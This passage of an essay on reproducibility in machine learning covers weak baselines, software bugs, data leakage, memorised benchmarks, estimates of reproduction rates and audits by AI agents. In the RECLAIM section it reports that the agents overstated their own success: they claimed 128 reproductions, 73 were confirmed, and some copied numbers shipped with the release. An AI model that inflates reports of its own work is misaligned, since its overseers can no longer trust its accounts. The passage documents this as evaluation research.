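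In *Reproducible Research: With Us or Against Us?*, the statistician Roger Peng (2012) replied to a later version of Drummond's argument. He agreed with much of it and added that a fraudster can easily make a fraud reproducible. But he drew the opposite conclusion, because people who want to challenge a finding need the materials to do so. Drummond seems right that a successful rerun adds little support to a claim. Critics seldom stop at a rerun, though. They add a stronger baseline, change a setting or look through the data, and how much they need the original files for this depends on what is wrong with the result.

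### Weak baselines in recommender systems

A recommender system suggests items such as films or songs based on what people have chosen before. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, collected 18 papers from four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 that proposed neural networks for this task. They reproduced seven with the authors' code and data. They then reran those experiments and added simple methods, such as recommending the most popular items to everyone or recommending items similar to those a user already has. They tried 35 settings for each simple method on each dataset.

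Simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. The seventh, Mult-VAE, did 10 to 20% better than the best simple method. But it was at most about 5% better than SLIM, a linear model from 2011, and it was slightly worse than SLIM on one common measure of the top 20 recommendations for Netflix data.

Tuning matters even for a simple method. One way to measure the similarity of two films is

number of people who watched both / (√(n₁ × n₂) + h),

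where n₁ and n₂ are the films' audiences and h is a setting. Suppose two obscure films have two viewers each, and they are the same two people. With h = 0 their similarity is 2/2 = 1, a perfect match on the evidence of two people. Two popular films with 200 viewers each, 160 of them shared, get only 160/200 = 0.8. With h = 10 the similarities are 2/12 = 0.17 and 160/210 = 0.76, so the match with more evidence behind it comes first.

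The paper on CMN, one of the six networks, compared it with a version of this method that lacked h. The tuned version ranked a user's hidden item in its top five slightly more often than CMN did on two of the paper's three datasets. On the third, Epinions, CMN beat the similarity methods and had the hidden item in its top five for 42% of users, but recommending the most popular items to everyone achieved this for 54%.

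Weak baselines can also spread from one paper to the next. Several later papers used NeuMF, another of the six, as a strong baseline, although the item similarity method beat it on one of NeuMF's two original datasets and SLIM beat it on the other.

The papers alone gave grounds for suspicion, since most said little about how the baselines had been tuned. To show that tuning made a difference, critics needed the same data, the same splits and the same scoring procedure. They needed the networks' code less, because they could have compared tuned baselines with the published scores. Running the networks as well made it unlikely that the difference came from the critics' own setup.

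Later studies found the same problem. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 12 reproducible networks, and simple methods could beat 11 of them. *A Worrying Reproducibility Study of Intent-Aware Recommendation Models* (Shehzad, Ferrari Dacrema and Jannach, 2025) tested five newer networks that try to infer why a person is browsing, and each lost to at least one traditional method. *Eval4DiRec* (2026) cites a study by Benigni and colleagues in which well-tuned simple methods often beat recommenders based on diffusion models, a type of network best known for generating images. However, Shehzad and colleagues mention another study in which some graph-based networks outperformed carefully tuned traditional methods.

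### Metric learning from 2006 to 2019

Image search and face recognition use metric learning, which trains a network to turn images into points, with images of the same kind of thing close together. Most papers in the field propose a new loss, the formula that training is meant to minimise. Many reported more than twice the accuracy of the 2006 contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

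Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, compared 13 losses, and one of them again with a special way of choosing training pairs, on three datasets. They used the same network and image processing throughout, tried 50 settings for each method without looking at the test data, and averaged ten runs. The table shows how often an image's nearest neighbour was of the same class:

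| Dataset | Contrastive loss, 2006 (%) | Best newer method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 76.2 |

The remaining gains were 3 to 4 points on two datasets and none on the bird dataset. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper. Its program used only half as many pairs as images in a batch, so a batch of 32 images gave 16 of the 496 possible pairs. Most later papers copied such scores instead of running the old losses again.

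Some of the unfairness was visible in the papers. A widely cited one from 2017 used ResNet50, while its competitors had used the older GoogleNet. Even before any metric learning, ResNet50 gets 48.7% on the bird dataset and GoogleNet 41.1%. Other advantages were visible only in released code. Most papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but the code for some of them used a more varied method that helps against overfitting. According to a comment in the code for a 2019 paper, freezing certain parameters adds 2 points on the bird dataset, which the paper doesn't mention. Most papers also reported results from settings or checkpoints chosen by test score.

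Testing every loss with the same setup can also be unfair. FastAP, the weakest loss on the bird dataset, caught up with the others when Musgrave and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256. Their results are good evidence that the reported doubling was false, but weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the losses.

### Understated starting scores in reinforcement learning

When researchers use reinforcement learning to improve a language model's reasoning, the main baseline is the same model before the extra training. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on this kind of training. One reported that a model became much better at mathematics even when its rewards were random.

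Chandak and colleagues compared the starting scores in the papers, without running new experiments, with those from the models' developers and from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who had tested many models under a common protocol. Most of the papers gave starting scores that were far too low, perhaps because the untrained model put its answers in the wrong format or was run with an unsuitable temperature or token limit. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one does when tested properly.

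The paper on random rewards reported that its starting model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored about 49% on the 500 problems of MATH500. Training raised that score by 21.4 points with random rewards and 28.8 with correct ones. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3% for the same model before this training. Measured from that score, the gains would be only about 6 and 14 points.

However, this subtraction mixes two test setups. A better setup might also raise the trained model's score, and if it raised both scores by 15 points, the reported gain would be real. Alternatively, training might have taught the model only to cope with one test's format. The published scores were enough to cast doubt on the gains, but not to determine how much of them was real. That would require running both models in the same setup, which requires the trained weights. Chandak and colleagues ask authors to release these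 weights, along with the output for each question.

Public weights let Hochlehnert and colleagues retest several models. One group had been trained from the same starting model, which scored 28.7% on AIME'24, a 30-problem competition. Three versions of Open-RS, which had seemed promising in its own paper, scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, gains well within the variation between runs. DeepScaleR, from the same group, scored 37.0% and also beat the starting model on the following year's competition.

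The effect of random rewards may also depend on the model. In the paper that reported the effect, it often failed to appear in other model families. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, likewise link such surprising results to how well the model already suits the task.

### A bug in shared software

Software bugs can make a baseline too weak even when researchers choose every setting carefully. Researchers usually train a reasoning model to imitate worked solutions first, then apply reinforcement learning. Many recent papers mix the two stages and report better results than this baseline. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found that two bugs in widely used training programs had weakened the baseline in several of these papers.

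The more harmful bug was in DeepSpeed, a library for training large models. A GPU often can't hold a whole batch of examples, so the program processes the batch in parts, adds up the gradients and then updates the weights once. If the user moved the update to the CPU to save GPU memory, DeepSpeed sent the CPU only the first part's gradients. If a batch was split into eight equal parts, seven-eighths of the examples would have had no effect on the weights.

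The other bug was that the program averaged the average losses of different parts, which gave too much weight to tokens in parts with short answers. Suppose one part has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1. The average over all tokens is (200 + 900)/1,000 = 1.1, but the program would compute 1.5.

Limozin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on worked solutions, both with and without the bugs, three times each. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 48.3 with both bugs and 54.0 with neither. An independent program without the DeepSpeed bug gave 53.8. The newer methods had run in software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so that bug lowered only the baseline's score.

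After reinforcement learning, the corrected baseline averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, while the best of five newer methods, SRFT, had reported 53.2. SRFT stayed ahead on three tests outside mathematics, 62.5 to 59.9. SRFT's paper also used unsuitable settings for its baseline. With better settings, SRFT's lead over training on worked solutions alone shrinks from 7.6 to 2.1 points. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the newer methods, once each, and relied on published scores for the others. Their run of LUFFY, one of the two, scored lower than its paper had reported, but the corrected baseline beat both scores.

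Anyone who reran the original baseline with the same version of DeepSpeed would have got the same low score. The fault was in a library the authors had reason to trust, so neither the papers nor their code would have shown it. A second program revealed it, as Drummond would have predicted. But Limozin and colleagues could find the faulty lines and submit a correction only because DeepSpeed's code is public.

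### Leakage in a released split

Leakage takes several forms. The same example, or a near copy, may be in both the training and the test data. The program may use the test data for preprocessing, for instance to select the most informative columns of a table. The model may receive information it wouldn't have in real use, such as a prescription for the illness it is supposed to predict. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by Kapoor and Narayanan as evidence that poor reproducibility severely affects sciences that use machine learning.

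Shehzad and colleagues found duplicates in the files for KGIN, a recommender from 2021. They ran its code on Last-FM, a music dataset, and measured recall, the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20 suggestions. The recall was more than twice what the paper reported. Suspicious of the gap, they examined the released split and found that leakage between the training and test data affected 17,290 of the 23,566 users. They merged the two sets, removed the duplicates and divided the data again. Several simple methods then beat KGIN, the best with a recall of 0.253.

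The corrected comparison somewhat favours the simple methods, because Shehzad and colleagues kept KGIN's original settings for the new split. The published score may also have come from a different split, since it was much lower than the score the files produced. Shehzad and colleagues contacted KGIN's authors about the mismatch without success.

A released split also exposed a related fault, a test set unlike the data it is meant to represent. SpectralCF, one of the seven networks in the first study by Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues, had 50% higher recall than the best simple method on its authors' split of MovieLens, a set of film ratings, but every simple method beat it on two other datasets. According to its paper, the split was random, so popular films should have been about equally common in the training and test parts. But the test part was far more concentrated on a few films, with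 a Gini index of 0.92 compared with about 0.79 for a random split. This index is 0 if all films are equally popular and close to 1 if a few get almost all the ratings.

SpectralCF's recall was 0.184 with new random splits and new settings for every method. Recommending the most popular films to everyone reached 0.185, and the best simple method reached 0.291. The authors gave no explanation when asked.

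Readers could not have found either fault from the papers, which described ordinary splits. Anyone with only the code and the dataset's name would have made their own split and got a lower score without knowing why. An exact rerun on the released split gives the inflated score, but anyone can also inspect the split files.

### Memorised questions and wrong answer keys

If a language model's training data contain the test questions, rerunning the test reproduces the model's inflated score. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the model memorised the answers to 100 and can solve 60% of the other 400. It gets 100 + 240 = 340 right, or 68%, every time somebody runs the test. On new questions of the same difficulty, it would get about 60%.

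Public weights let others test a model on new questions. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained by reinforcement learning. It scored 30.7% on AIME'24, ten points more than its starting model, but 7.8% on AIME'25, about a point less than its starting model. LIMR may have memorised questions from the older test. Its developers may also have chosen settings that happened to suit that test, or the newer problems may have been too hard for the training to help. Searching the training data could show whether it contained the questions, which can't be determined from the paper's score.

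Wrong labels have a similar effect. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a model that answers everything correctly scores 95%, while one that has memorised the key scores 100%. Rescoring with the same key reproduces both numbers. Readers need the test data to find the wrong labels.

### Contested prize-winning papers

Even prize-winning papers can have such faults. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes several disputes, including one over a paper that won an Outstanding Paper award at the ICML conference in 2022. The paper claimed that dataset condensation, which replaces the training data with a small synthetic set, protects people's privacy and still yields accurate models. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues replied that statistical tests showed no better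 privacy than a naive baseline, and that a standard method outperformed the new one. They also objected that the paper's proof assumed something stronger than what it set out to prove. A reader could find that flaw by reading the paper, but not by rerunning the experiments.

A 2023 winner, on training models without choosing a learning rate, could also be criticized from the paper alone. Francesco Orabona, a researcher in the same area, argued that its core contribution was eight years old and that stronger guarantees already existed. Only someone who knew the older literature could have noticed this.

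In other disputes, critics had to change the experiment to show that the result was misleading. Several prominent papers, one of them in *Nature*, warned that future models would quickly deteriorate if they trained on the output of earlier ones. In the experiments, each new model learned only from its predecessor's output. Rerunning them would presumably have confirmed the decline, but when critics mixed in real data, they found little or no deterioration.

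Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed the evidence published in one of the few papers that the ICLR conference chose for talks in 2025. They also ran further experiments with the paper's released code, and concluded that the evidence didn't support its central claim.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe these disputes mainly from the critics' side and say little about how the criticized authors answered. They are not neutral, since Orabona is one of them and some wrote the critiques about deteriorating models. Authors can leave a criticism unanswered because the largest machine learning conferences have no regular way to attach a correction to a published paper.

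Critics make mistakes too. In 2025 a team reported that "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", a defence against adversarial examples, was not robust. The team later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims.

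## How often published results can be reproduced

Mistakes by critics also distort estimates of how many published results hold up, because a failed reproduction may be the fault of whoever attempted it. Estimates for AI papers range from under 10% to 86%. Each is the share of counted papers that passed, which depends on how the researchers picked the papers, which files they used, how long they tried, what they accepted as a pass and how they treated papers they couldn't finish reproducing.

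### Attempts by people

Edward Raff (2019) spent several years trying to reproduce 255 machine learning papers by writing new code without using the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (63.5%). According to Gundersen and colleagues in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Raff counted a paper as reproduced if 75% of its claims held up, and chose papers that were relevant to a software library Raff was building. The sample therefore leans towards statistical methods, and Raff got better at implementing them with practice. Gundersen and colleagues think 63.5% is probably too high for machine learning as a whole. They also write that the rate rose to 84% after Raff contacted authors, but they don't say how many papers that figure covers.

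Results in language processing look much worse when a reproduction must match the published score exactly. Momeni and colleagues cite a review by Belz and others (2021) that compared published scores with those from later reproductions. Only 14.03% of the pairs matched, and in 59.2% the new score was worse. The other 86% is not the share of papers that failed, because the review counted each score separately and treated even 84.01 in place of 84.00 as a mismatch. A paper with 40 scores therefore counts 40 times as much as a paper with one.

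The direction of the differences is more informative. If both percentages refer to all pairs, the new score was better in about 27% of them and worse more than twice as often. Chance alone should produce about equal numbers of better and worse scores. Reporting the best of several runs would cause such an imbalance, but so would rerunning an unfamiliar method with poor settings.

Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 needed data or hardware that the team couldn't get. The team spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22, and reproduced six of the seven papers with public code and data (86%) and five of the 15 with public data only (33%).

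These rates include partial successes, which needed only one matching experiment. One paper without code had 68 experiments, of which the team completed eight. Only one of the eight agreed with the paper, but the paper still counts towards the 33%. Another paper, with code, counts as a full success although the team completed only one of its ten experiments. If only full successes counted, the rates would be 71% with code and 7% without. The data-only rate also counts five papers that gave no result as failures, and excluding them would raise it to 50%.

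Gundersen and colleagues cite a study with a lower success rate using public code. Arvan, Pina and Parde (2022) reproduced only two of eight language processing papers that had both code and data.

### Whether sharing code causes success

With so few papers, the gap between 86% and 33% could be partly luck. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 6% of the time if code made no difference.

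Even if the gap is real, code may not be the cause. Authors who release their code may be more careful with their experiments and descriptions. Some of the papers with code were also unusually easy to reproduce. One of the seven introduced XGBoost, a library that many people use and maintain, so others had presumably fixed many of its faults before the team tried it.

Code also helps by saving time. The team ran out of time on seven of the ten data-only papers that failed or gave no result. A programmer who has to write everything from the description will finish fewer experiments in 40 hours, however careful the original authors were.

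Momeni and colleagues ran something closer to an experiment, in which 47 people each tried to run one method from computational social science. The team had already confirmed that all the code worked. Eighteen people got a public repository with its original instructions, 19 got one with improved instructions, and ten got improved instructions and a ready-made software environment. Better instructions reduced errors, and the group with the ready-made environment had the highest success rate and finished fastest. The groups used different repositories, so some of the difference may come from the code itself, but the results are still evidence that the quality of a release affects success, whoever the authors are.

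Gundersen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that incomplete or poorly documented code matters little as long as it is public, but their data can't support this. Most faults in code can be found only in papers that have code, and the team reproduced six of the seven papers that did, so almost any such fault would appear mainly among the successes. For example, all four papers with unspecified random seeds were successes, but this isn't evidence that leaving out the seed helps.

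Their findings about data are more convincing, because faulty data can affect papers with or without code. In five papers, the dataset online didn't match the one described, and in four, the authors hadn't explained how they split the data. None of these papers could be reproduced.

### An estimate from 56,800 papers

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to check all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven things, including code, open datasets and a description of the hardware. Among the 52,328 empirical papers, the share with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%, and the share with neither fell from 29% to 4%.

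This is good evidence that habits have changed. The researchers tested their method against papers that people had labeled and checked another 160 papers by hand. But a link to code may lead to an empty repository, as it did in a few of the fault prediction papers.

They also estimate that reproducibility rose from 28% to 64%. Nobody reran any of the papers for this estimate. It combines the sharing rates with the 86% and 33% from the 22 older papers. In 2024, 64% of papers had code and open data, and another 27% had only open data:

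0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.64.

For 2014, the same calculation is 0.11 × 0.86 + 0.57 × 0.33 = 0.28.

The other papers used private data. Coakley and colleagues write that such papers can be excluded, but their calculation keeps them in the denominator, which counts them as failures. Their share fell from 32% in 2014 to 9% in 2024, so including them makes the rise look steeper. Excluding them gives 42% for 2014 and 70% for 2024.

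The estimate also uses the older study's lenient standard. If only full successes count, it goes from 12% to 48%. The two rates are very uncertain because one comes from seven papers and the other from 15. If both were at the low end of their 95% confidence intervals, the estimate for 2024 would be 35%, and if both were at the high end, it would be 78%.

A more basic problem is that the calculation treats sharing code as having the same effect in every year. If mainly careful authors shared code in 2014, the estimated reproducibility would have risen as others began sharing it, even if no more papers were reproducible. Some real improvement is likely because code saves time, but these data aren't enough to measure it.

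### Audits by AI agents

AI agents can examine far more papers than people have time for. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent called AuditOwl compare 100 randomly chosen empirical papers with their code. It could retrieve code for 87. After a second pass that tried to refute each finding, 609 discrepancies remained, with a median of seven per paper. Most were missing code or mismatches between the paper and the code.

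Eleven machine learning researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged two (1.7%) wrong and another ten trivial. The rate of false alarms was low, but this check didn't measure how many problems AuditOwl missed.

Other evaluations report the share of errors that an auditor catches without its rate of false alarms, which *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) warns against. In Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott's *Verifying the Verifiers* (2026), which is about papers that evaluate public policies, the share of errors caught rose from about 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with Codex 5.6 Sol in July 2026. However, they measured how often an older model's findings were valid, so the 99% has no matching figure for false alarms.

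AuditOwl found code for every result it traced in only eight of the 100 papers. This figure measures how often the code was complete, not how often the results could be reproduced. A paper that lacks the script for one of its tables would be left out of the eight even if all its claims were true. A paper with complete code could also be wrong, because checking where numbers came from shows only that the files agree with each other, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* points out.

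SAI, co-founded by Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago, examined the 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for talks, the top 0.7% of almost 24,000 submissions. Its system downloaded code, models and data, ran the experiments it could, and compared the results with each paper's claims. 虎嗅网 reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed 105 full reproductions, but doesn't explain the extra one. In 34 papers, more than 40% of the claims held up, and in only eight did more than 80% hold up.

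The denominator for these figures is uncertain. 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, an article on another Chinese site, gives the same counts, 34 and eight, but out of 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. The 92 may be among the 105, but this isn't clear from either article. Eight papers are 7.6% of 105, 8.7% of 92 and 4.8% of all 168.

The share of papers counted as failures depends heavily on the threshold. 程 describes 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, meaning that 40% or less of each paper's claims held up. In 虎嗅网's summary, over 90% of the papers failed, because more than 80% of a paper's claims had to hold up. The 99.2% in the title of 程's article comes from a different study, in which a checker built on GPT-5 flagged objective errors in papers, such as wrong formulas. About one in six of its flags was wrong.

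SAI reproduced only 28 to 30% of the claims in the median paper it checked. This figure counts as failures the experiments that SAI didn't run, stopped early or couldn't fit on its hardware. Excluding them raises the median to 42 to 50%, so a good part of the shortfall came from SAI's own limits. Other failures had causes on the authors' side, such as missing files, broken dependencies and results that didn't match.

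The largest effort so far was a competition in July and August 2026. Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, invited people to have their coding agents reproduce ICML 2026 papers and publish logs of the work. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and counted 266 (12%) as fully reproduced. In 23%, at least one claim was falsified or contested.

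For 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results. Each time, at least one team must have made a mistake or tested something different, and anyone who read only that team's log would have drawn the wrong conclusion. People who reviewed the claimed falsifications found that some of them were wrong, too.

The rules encouraged quick work. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026) offered the first 750 participants $20 each in GPU credit, enough for about ten hours on a high-end GPU at $2 an hour. According to a reply to a forum post by ProCreations, who came second, the leading entrant filed 363 logs, about 19 a day during the competition. The points listed in that reply fit a rule that awarded two points for each claim verified or falsified and one for a toy-scale test.

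Some tests had little to do with the paper being tested. One entry, *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, gave a language model ten problems to see whether a second attempt helped, and offered this in place of testing the claims of most language model papers. Its author asked only for toy-scale points.

The competition uncovered real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a program whose loss function differed from the one in the theory, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler tokens that make texts equally long. Another claim seemed true in short experiments and failed only in longer ones. Abid reports that some of the papers' authors confirmed the findings and began corrections.

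Authors can also clear up problems during an audit. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes agents that checked 74 figures and 59 tables, with a second agent verifying each result. Human reviewers compared the new plots with the published ones and found a good match whenever the code ran successfully and the computing budget was sufficient. A second audit and discussions with the authors addressed the remaining questions about ten papers. The experiments must have been small, since the agents spent only 6.34 hours running commands in the first round.

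### Why the rates cannot be ranked

These attempts differ in almost everything that affects a rate:

| Attempt | Papers counted | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff, without authors' code | 255, chosen to suit a software library | 75% of claims hold up | 63.5% |
| 40 hours per paper, with code and data | 7, highly cited | At least one experiment agrees | 86% |
| 40 hours per paper, with data only | 15, highly cited | At least one experiment agrees | 33% |
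| AuditOwl | 100, chosen at random | Agent finds code for every traced result | 8% |
| SAI | 92 or 105, chosen for talks | More than 80% of claims hold up | 9% or 8% |
| ICML 2026 competition | 2,226, chosen by participants | Paper fully reproduced | 12% |

The studies defined success differently, so the drop from 63.5% to 8% does not show that research quality declined. Under Raff's 75% standard, between eight and 34 of SAI's papers would have passed, so SAI's rate could be up to four times as high. If at least one success were enough, the competition's rate would be 51% instead of 12%.

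Changing the standard can't correct for how papers were chosen. Only AuditOwl randomly sampled papers from a conference, so only its rate can be extended to the rest of that conference's empirical papers. Participants in the competition could pick papers that looked easy to reproduce or papers that looked wrong, since either verdict earned points.

The same study can be cited with different success rates. Collberg and Proebsting tried to build and run the code behind computer science papers, without checking the results. Gundersen and colleagues quote the study's success rate as 32%, and Coakley and colleagues quote it as 48.3%, presumably because they use different cut-offs for how much effort was allowed.

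### What an agent's failure means

An agent may fail to reproduce a result because the claim is false, but also because a file is missing, the computing budget is too small or the agent made a mistake. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) offer the most detailed evidence on how common these causes are. They gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they chose one number in advance from the experiment that needed the least computing among those supporting the main claim, and set a tolerance and a computing budget. For one paper on adapting models that process images and text, the agent had to reach an accuracy close to 79.42% on a set of satellite images.

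Each agent tried each paper once. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, then graded the attempt from its logs and outputs, ignoring the agent's own verdict unless the evidence supported it. The best agent reproduced 41% of the papers whose authors had released code, data and weights. The best rate was 27% for papers without weights, where the agent had to train the model, and 15% for papers without code. All four agents did worst on the papers without code. As in the human study, the groups contain different papers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of releasing code.

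Salunkhe and colleagues also had a language model label the main outcome of each attempt:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Reproduced the number | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance | 76 |
| Rewrote the method without checking it against the paper | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Measured the wrong released file | 38 |
| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
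| Could not build or install the software | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

Only the 76 attempts in the second row are much evidence against a paper, and they are less than a quarter of the failures. Even these are ambiguous, because the difference could come from the seed, the hardware or an error the grader missed. Nobody reproduced the same papers by hand on the same computers, which would have helped separate these causes.

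Most of the other failures look like the agents' fault, but some don't. For seven papers, a setting in the released model's description or configuration file differed from the one in the paper, so an agent could easily have measured the wrong thing. Some installation failures came from the testers' computers. One agent had eight installation failures on papers with full releases, five of them because packages didn't exist for that type of processor.

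The computing budget rarely caused failures. Failed attempts used only 29% of it on average. On the 12 papers that needed the most computing, the four agents together used 6.2% of their budget and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Budgets matter more in other tests, such as NatureBench, which gives agents four hours per task and attributes 24.4% of failures to a lack of time or resources.

Agents also misjudge their own success. They claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but the grader confirmed only 73 (one more than in the table, because the labels came from a separate process). MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successes and had ten confirmed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest of the four, claimed only 19 and had 27 confirmed. The grader's agreement with human graders was 0.82 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. If both accepted the same number of attempts, they would have agreed on about 60 of the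 73.

An attempt cost about $12 on average, or $66 for each confirmed success. This is far less than SAI's median estimate of $8,900 per paper, but that estimate covered rerunning every experiment, while RECLAIM requires only one number from the cheapest suitable experiment.

Stronger agents would probably succeed more often. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, but they report that recent models have nearly solved CORE-Bench, an older test that includes only papers whose released code is known to reproduce the results. RECLAIM's papers have no such guarantee, so some may be impossible for any agent to reproduce.

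An agent's failure to reproduce a result is stronger evidence against the paper when the agent is more capable. Suppose 90% of a set of results are reproducible, and an agent succeeds on 45% of those and never on the rest. Its overall success rate is then about 41%, the same as the best agent's on papers with full releases. When it fails, the chance that the result is reproducible drops only from 90% to 83% (0.9 × 0.55/(0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1)). If the agent could reproduce 95% of the reproducible results, a failure would lower that chance to 31%.

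Even a weaker agent's failure to reproduce a result can be informative if the log shows that it ran the right experiment at full scale, because that rules out most explanations in which the published result is correct. If several teams independently did the same and all got a similar, lower number, the published one is probably wrong.

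## What to release, and what conferences and leaderboards require

When Salunkhe and colleagues had AI agents reproduce published numbers, the agents measured the wrong released file in 38 attempts. Authors could prevent many such mistakes by listing which file goes with each number. They know this when they write the paper, but someone else may need days to work it out.

### A table that links numbers to files

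A release should therefore start with a table that has a row for every number in the paper, or at least for every number behind a claim. For an invented paper, it might begin like this:

| Number in the paper | File | Command | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.0, new method, mean of five seeds | results/new.csv | make table2 | 5 seconds |
| 83.0, baseline, mean of five seeds | results/baseline.csv | make table2 | 5 seconds |
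| 79.1, without augmentation, one seed | results/ablation.csv | make table3 | 5 seconds |
| 2.1 million trainable parameters | weights/seed1.pt | make count | 1 minute |

If the authors copied a baseline's score from an older paper, they can name that paper in the table instead of a file, so readers know they can't recompute the score. Authors also make fewer mistakes if they fill in the paper's tables with a script that reads the output files than if they copy the numbers by hand.

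*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a far larger version, in which 936 AI agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. The agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files they came from. In audits, agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every one they tested.

An experiment could be unsound even when its numbers were correctly linked to files. One agent reported an accuracy of 91.7%, then audited its own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, the accuracy was 64.6% and no longer statistically significant. A ledger also helps outsiders only if they get the files it points to.

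### From raw results to training code

The other files should come in the order a checker would use them. Raw results and the script that builds the tables come first, since anyone can run that script in seconds. The scoring code and the model's outputs come next, then the weights, with each weights file labeled with its hash and the table row it belongs to. A checker who gets stuck at one step still has the results of the earlier ones.

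To run the weights, the checker needs the right software. Authors can list the exact version of every library, including those that other libraries install. They can also supply a container, which packages the libraries and system tools to run on another computer. The container is safer because a listed version may disappear from the internet, but it doesn't include the GPU or its driver.

Authors should release the training code and the hyperparameter search code for the baselines as well as the new method. They should also state the range they searched and the score they used to pick the winner, because readers can't tell from the final settings alone how much the choice of score affected the results. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods for survival analysis, which predicts how long it takes until an event such as a patient's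 death. The models predicted the time better than a simple baseline in 72% of cases when the researchers chose settings by the error in the predicted time, but in only about half when they used either of two common scores.

Dening and colleagues also searched a fixed grid of settings instead of drawing them at random, so others can repeat the search exactly. They limited each of their 1,470 experiments to 15 hours, so the study took at most 22,050 hours, or about two and a half years on one machine. Authors should report their total computing time, the type of processor and the runs they discarded, so that others can decide in advance what they have the computing time to repeat.

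Fixing the seed at the start of a program is not enough to reproduce results if someone later edits the code. Ahmed and colleagues point out that random numbers depend on the order in which the parts of a program run. If a user adds a line that picks a random example to plot, every later random choice changes. Their software, Recourse Bench, resets the seed for each part to avoid this.

Authors should release the data itself if they can, because the original source may change. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text as well as numbers, draws on 33 sources and uses only the most recent year of data available. Rebuilding it from the same sources two years later would probably give different rows. If authors are not allowed to share the data, as with many hospital records, they can explain how to apply for access and give the hash and row count of each file they used.

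### A quick test and a permanent copy

A release should include a test that runs in a few minutes on an ordinary computer. One part can train the model for two updates on 50 examples, which reveals missing files and broken installations. Another can load the released weights, make predictions for 20 test examples and compare them with stored predictions. If the two sets differ by more than a rounding error, the checker probably has the wrong weights, preprocessing or library version. Passing the test doesn't confirm the published score, but failing it alerts the checker to a problem before they start a full run that takes a week.

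Ahmed and colleagues built a more demanding set of tests into Recourse Bench. They had the original code and data for 18 of its 27 methods. They listed each paper's claims, reran experiments behind them where they could, and counted a score as reproduced if it was within 15% of the published one. The idea comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun the same tests after every change to check whether it broke anything.

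The method APAS passed 57 of 58 comparisons and CFVAE passed all 32, but DiverseDist passed only 57 of 132. Its distances and running times changed with the optimisation settings, and running times also depend on the computer. Some methods, such as FACE, had no exact published scores, so the team only checked on synthetic data that they work as described.

A tolerance of 15% doesn't suit every score. If a paper reports an accuracy of 84.0%, any rerun between 71.4% and 96.6% would pass, which is far too lenient for most benchmark claims. The one score that APAS failed was 0.068 instead of 0.093, a difference of only 0.025. Authors could set a better tolerance for each score based on how much it varies across their own runs.

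Ahmed and colleagues also report a measure without a pass mark, the standard deviation of the published and reproduced scores divided by their mean, with a correction for small samples:

CV* = (1 + 1/(4n)) × s/|m|.

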